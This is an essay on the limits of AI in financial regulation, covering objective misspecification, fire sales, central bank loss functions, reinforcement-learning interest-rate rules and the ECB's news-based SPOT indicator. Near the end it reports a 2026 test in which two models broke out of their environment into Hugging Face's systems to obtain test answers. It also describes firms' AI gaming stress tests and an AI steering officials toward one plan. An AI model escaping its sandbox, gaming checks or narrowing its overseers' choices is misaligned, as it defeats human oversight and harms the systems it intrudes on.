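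A supervisor could easily make the mistake of telling an AI system only to minimise the number of bank failures. The AI could then merge ten weak banks into one, so that at most one can fail, or ban risky lending altogether. A penalty for lost lending would discourage the ban, but someone would have to decide how much lending to give up for a safer financial system.

Suppose a rule would cut the yearly chance of a crisis from 2.3% to 1.3% and cost 0.1% of national income a year. On average, the rule is worth having if a crisis costs more than 10% of a year's national income. Economists can estimate that cost, but the average doesn't show who loses a job, a business or their savings. A government that cares about who bears the losses needs more than one number in its objective.

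### Profit on most days, survival on the worst

Private firms have a clearer objective. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of lecture slides, Danielsson describes it as maximising profit subject to not going bankrupt, an idea he takes from a 1952 paper by A. D. Roy. The firm pursues profit on perhaps 999 days in a thousand, when bankruptcy is not a threat, and puts survival first on the remaining day. The figure is illustrative, but at 250 trading days a year it would mean one such day every four years. A system that learned a firm's goals from a few ordinary years of data might have no examples of what the firm does to survive.

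A firm's sensible attempt to survive can bring down other firms. Suppose ten banks each hold bonds worth 100 and owe 95. Bad news lowers the value of each bank's bonds to 98, so all ten can still pay their debts. But whenever one bank sells all its bonds, every other bank's bonds lose 0.8 in value. If the banks sell one after another, the first gets 98, the second 97.2, the third 96.4 and the fourth 95.6. The fifth gets 94.8 and cannot repay its debts, and neither can the five after it.

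All ten banks would have survived if none had sold. But a bank that expects the others to sell does best to sell first, like the investors in the simulated fund. This is called a fire sale, and it can happen even when no bank has a faulty objective or misunderstands its situation. Danielsson and Uthemann give two real examples in which trading programs sold because prices were falling, which made prices fall further: the stock market crash of October 1987 and the losses of computer-driven funds in August 2007. The 2007 programs did not account for what would happen if many funds sold together.

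In principle, a regulator could charge each seller for the losses it causes. The first sale costs the other nine banks 0.8 each, or 7.2 in total. A charge of 7.2 would exceed the 3 that the first seller has left after its debts, so selling would no longer save it. But to set the charge, the regulator would need to know how far a large sale moves prices during a panic. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) lists this among the things for which there are no data.

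### How rare and how political are crises?

Crises are rare in any single country but less rare across many countries together. Researchers have trained useful warning models by pooling long records from many countries. Danielsson and Uthemann write that every crisis has the same three underlying causes: heavy borrowing, self-preservation under stress, and a system too opaque for firms to trust each other. A model can learn to look for heavy borrowing even if it can't predict which event will cause the panic.

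They also argue that crises are almost bound to surprise the authorities, because the authorities would otherwise have prevented them. That is true of the crises that happened, but it doesn't show how many others the authorities foresaw and stopped. Danielsson acknowledges in his 2025 slides that prevented crises are unknown. The historical record therefore makes foresight look less effective than it is.

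Some data are also missing because of decisions that people could change. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann write that before 2008 nobody collected some of the data needed to see the danger, and the law prevented authorities from combining much of the rest.

The political premise is stronger, although some of the evidence for it concerns methods more than goals. For example, Danielsson and Uthemann cite Sweden's 1992 decision to separate banks' good assets from their bad ones, which was a creative way to pursue a familiar goal. An AI system could search for such methods under a fixed objective.

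An objective such as "prevent a bank's collapse" does not settle who should bear the losses. When Switzerland rescued Credit Suisse, holders of one kind of bond lost about 16 billion francs, while shareholders, who normally lose first, received about 3 billion. Many bondholders went to court.

### Loss functions that central banks already use

Monetary policy shows that officials can turn a political aim into a formula. A common loss function for a central bank is

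loss = 0.5 × (inflation − 2)² + 0.5 × (output gap)²

The output gap is the percentage by which national output differs from the level the economy can sustain. If inflation is 3% and output is 1% below that level, the loss is 1. If inflation is 4% and output is at that level, the loss is 2. Because the formula squares each miss, one large miss adds more to the loss than two small ones.

Economists at central banks use such formulas to compare possible paths for interest rates. The Bundesbank (2023), Germany's central bank, describes the resulting "optimal policy projections" as an optimisation meant to fulfil the European Central Bank's mandate. The projections start with an economic forecast and an estimate of how interest rate changes would alter it. According to SUERF's *A primer on optimal policy projections*, the loss function then ranks the paths in a way that approximates policymakers'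 preferences. The European treaties put price stability first and allow other goals only if they don't interfere with it. A weighted sum expresses this priority imperfectly, since a large enough gain in output can outweigh higher inflation.

Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, had an agent learn an interest-rate rule under this loss function. They first used US data from mid-1987 to mid-2007 to estimate how inflation and output respond to interest rates, and built two versions of a simulated economy, one with linear equations and one with small neural networks. The agent then set interest rates in the simulation. Its reward was the negative of the loss, with a large extra penalty for missing a target by more than two percentage points.

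Hinterlang and Tänzer reran the 20 years under the learned rules. In the neural-network economy, the best rule cut the loss by more than 43%. In the linear economy, the best rule cut it from 1.91 to 1.80, or about 6%. Most of the larger reduction therefore depends on whether the neural networks describe the economy correctly. There is reason to doubt that they do, because when output was below its sustainable level, higher interest rates raised inflation in the neural-network economy, the opposite of what economists usually expect. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that events in the 1990s might explain this.

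One of the learned rules also lowered interest rates when output was well above its sustainable level and inflation was above target, a situation in which most central bankers would raise them. The agent may never have encountered it in training. The simpler linear rules have better support, because they generally kept inflation and output steadier than standard rules did when Hinterlang and Tänzer tested them in 11 other economic models.

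Even a clear mandate leaves room for judgement in choosing the formula. US law requires the Federal Reserve to promote employment, but the formula uses output, which typically moves about twice as far as unemployment. Equal weights of 0.5 on inflation and unemployment would therefore correspond to a weight of 0.125 on output. Hinterlang and Tänzer kept the weight on output at 0.5, four times as high, citing research that found this better for social welfare.

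The loss function also leaves out financial stability. It has no term for bank losses, household debt or house prices, so a rule can score well while banks build up dangerous loans, as long as inflation and output stay near their targets. Hinterlang and Tänzer excluded the years after the financial crisis began because central banks were then using other tools, such as large asset purchases.

Later work has varied both the methods and the goals. Sheryl Chen and colleagues (2025), at Stanford University, compared nine learning methods under a similar loss for inflation and unemployment, and plain Q-learning with a table did best. More sophisticated methods do not necessarily help when economic data are scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Khundadze and Semmler that added debt to the goals in a model of the euro area's north and south.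 The learned policy included money transfers between the two regions, which a central bank has no mandate to decide. Adding a goal closer to financial stability therefore produced a policy that requires political decisions.

### When people learn the rule

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a more basic problem, now called the Lucas critique. People's behaviour depends partly on public policy, so a pattern found under one policy may disappear under another.

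Suppose inflation follows

inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5)

When people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is 5% in years with 2% inflation and 3% in years with 3% inflation. A system trained on data from these years would learn that one extra percentage point of inflation lowers unemployment by two points. But if the central bank aims for 3% inflation every year, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly. Unemployment then returns to 5%, but inflation stays at 3%.

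Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge that the critique applies to their simulation, in which the equations stay the same whatever rule the agent learns. They expect the effect to be small because the Federal Reserve was already targeting inflation in practice in those years. Their test in 11 other models supports this to some extent, since people in such models usually adjust their expectations to the rule. But real people may not adjust as those models assume.

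Danielsson and Uthemann think AI can partly overcome the problem if its training data include past policy changes, because it can then learn how people responded. This helps explain why monetary policy is easier to automate than crisis management. Central banks have changed interest rates many times, but they have seldom dealt with the failure of a giant bank.

### A narrower target

Authorities can also measure one part of financial stability instead of defining all of it. The European Central Bank's (ECB) broad definition, reproduced in The Living Library's *From dictionaries to AI*, covers the smooth allocation of financial resources, effective risk management by financial institutions, and the system's ability to absorb shocks. No single number captures all of that. In the 2026 ECB working paper *A SPOT in the dark*, Kellner, Lang and colleagues measure how much warning the news contains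 of events that could set off a crisis.

SPOT ("Severity and Probability Of potential Trigger events") used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to process about a million *Financial Times* articles published since 2005. The model first discarded articles that were not mainly about economics or finance. It then looked for warnings of events that could seriously harm the euro area within a year, using written definitions of harm that included shrinking output, bank losses and large withdrawals of deposits. Finally, it scored each event's probability and severity separately, each from 0 to 3.

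The SPOT indicator is the average of probability times severity over all economic and financial articles, counting those without a warning as 0. If 20 of 100 articles contain a warning and each scores 2 for both probability and severity, SPOT is 0.8. If 35 contain a warning and each scores 3 for probability and 2 for severity, SPOT is 2.1, close to the highest quarterly value between 2005 and 2025.

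SPOT peaked around the start of the 2008 financial crisis, the euro area's debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. GPT-4o-mini's training data ran to October 2023, so its output may reflect how these events turned out, although it was instructed to use only the article. Hindsight cannot explain another rise in 2026, during a war in the Middle East. That rise shows that SPOT responds to alarming news, but not that it can predict a crisis.

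Kellner and colleagues also used SPOT to estimate how weak economic growth might be, defined as the level it should fall below only 10% of the time. Their error measure penalises growth one point below the estimate nine times as heavily as growth one point above it. Adding SPOT improved the estimates more than adding other common risk indicators did, and combining it with a measure of financial vulnerabilities improved them further. The data ran only from 2005 to early 2024, a period with few separate crises.

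SPOT misses any danger that journalists haven't noticed, and it doesn't show how officials should respond to the rest. It could also become less reliable if markets knew that the ECB acted on it. An article reporting that SPOT had risen might count as a warning and push SPOT up further. The Cyprus Mail reports that Kellner and colleagues suggest applying similar methods to social media posts, which would be much easier to manipulate than newspaper articles. The ECB sensibly treats such tools as a complement to expert judgement and stress tests.

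### From advice to automatic rescues

Since 2024, Danielsson and Uthemann have paid more attention to how fast crises unfold. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they use a game-theoretic model to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe. In a 2025 policy brief, they add that AI systems may absorb small shocks, making markets look calmer, but amplify large ones by all selling at once. A crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, too little time for officials to meet.

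They therefore recommend direct links through which an authority's AI could query firms' systems about how they would react to a shock. They also want central banks to consider emergency lending that starts automatically when a market indicator reaches a set level. In the example of the ten banks, a promise to lend each bank 96 against its bonds would let each repay its debt of 95, so none would need to sell first.

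An automatic loan doesn't require a definition of financial stability, because it only commits the central bank to one action under one condition. It therefore doesn't conflict with their view that nobody can specify the right objective in advance, which Danielsson raises in his 2025 slides when he asks, "How to tell AI what to do when we don't know what we want?"

The Lucas critique still applies, because the promise changes how firms behave beforehand. Suppose a fund borrows as much as it can while still surviving the worst fall in prices it expects. If it expects a fall of at most 25%, it can borrow $3 for every $1 of its own. If it believes the central bank will stop any fall at 10%, it can borrow $9. A 12% fall would then bankrupt the fund, although it would have survived it before the promise. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest safeguards such as collateral requirements and lending less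 than the collateral is worth. These protect the central bank's money, but they may not stop the fund from borrowing more elsewhere.

Danielsson's view of microprudential rules has changed too. In 2024, he and Uthemann saw the clear and fairly stable rulebook mainly as an advantage for supervisors who use AI. The August 2026 slides describe the same rulebook as an unusually good target for private firms' AI to optimise against. The precise objective that makes a supervisor's AI easier to train also shows firms exactly what they have to satisfy. A firm's system could find a form of borrowing that the rules don't count as borrowing, or get a portfolio through a stress test without making it safer. Supervisors, who still rely heavily on people to read reports, might not notice.

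### Would a more capable model know what people meant?

Danielsson and Uthemann wrote in 2024 that AI merely matched patterns, and that a system able to understand people's thoughts would be far more useful in a crisis. They mention that ChatGPT gave a sensible answer when asked whether admirals may sink their own ships, but add that its training data probably included accounts of EURISKO. Models have become much more capable since then, which weakens this part of their argument. A current model would probably infer that a minister who asks for fewer bank failures does not want ten weak banks merged into one.

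AI can also look for goals that officials have never written down. *OptScientist* (2026) describes a system that searches for a formula to explain recorded decisions. When applied to central banks' quarterly decisions, the system found that policy seemed to follow a hidden target that rose when the economy was strong and fell when the financial system was fragile. But a central bank might cut interest rates in a fragile system to protect banks, or because it expects inflation to fall. As with an investor's holdings, the decisions alone may not be enough to tell which reason applies.

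Even a model that understands what people want may not do it. Danielsson's 2026 slides describe a July 2026 OpenAI test of hacking ability in which two models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to get the answers to the test, and their greater capability gave them more ways to reach that narrow goal.

The political premise holds even if models improve, because in a crisis there may be no settled goal for a model to infer. If ministers disagree about whether taxpayers or bondholders should pay, they can use a better forecast to estimate each group's losses, but they still have to decide who should bear them. The 2026 slides go further, stating that AI has "no inherent advantages" in preventing crises, even with all the literature and data. This is too pessimistic, since a system that can compare hundreds of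 rescue plans in an hour would help officials who have only a weekend to act.

One solution is to let AI work out the options and leave the choice to people with the authority to make it. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that this may give officials less control than it seems to, because a system could offer them one sensible plan and one disastrous one. They advise authorities to consult systems from several vendors on important questions. That would make it harder for one system to limit officials' options, unless the systems all share the same blind spots.
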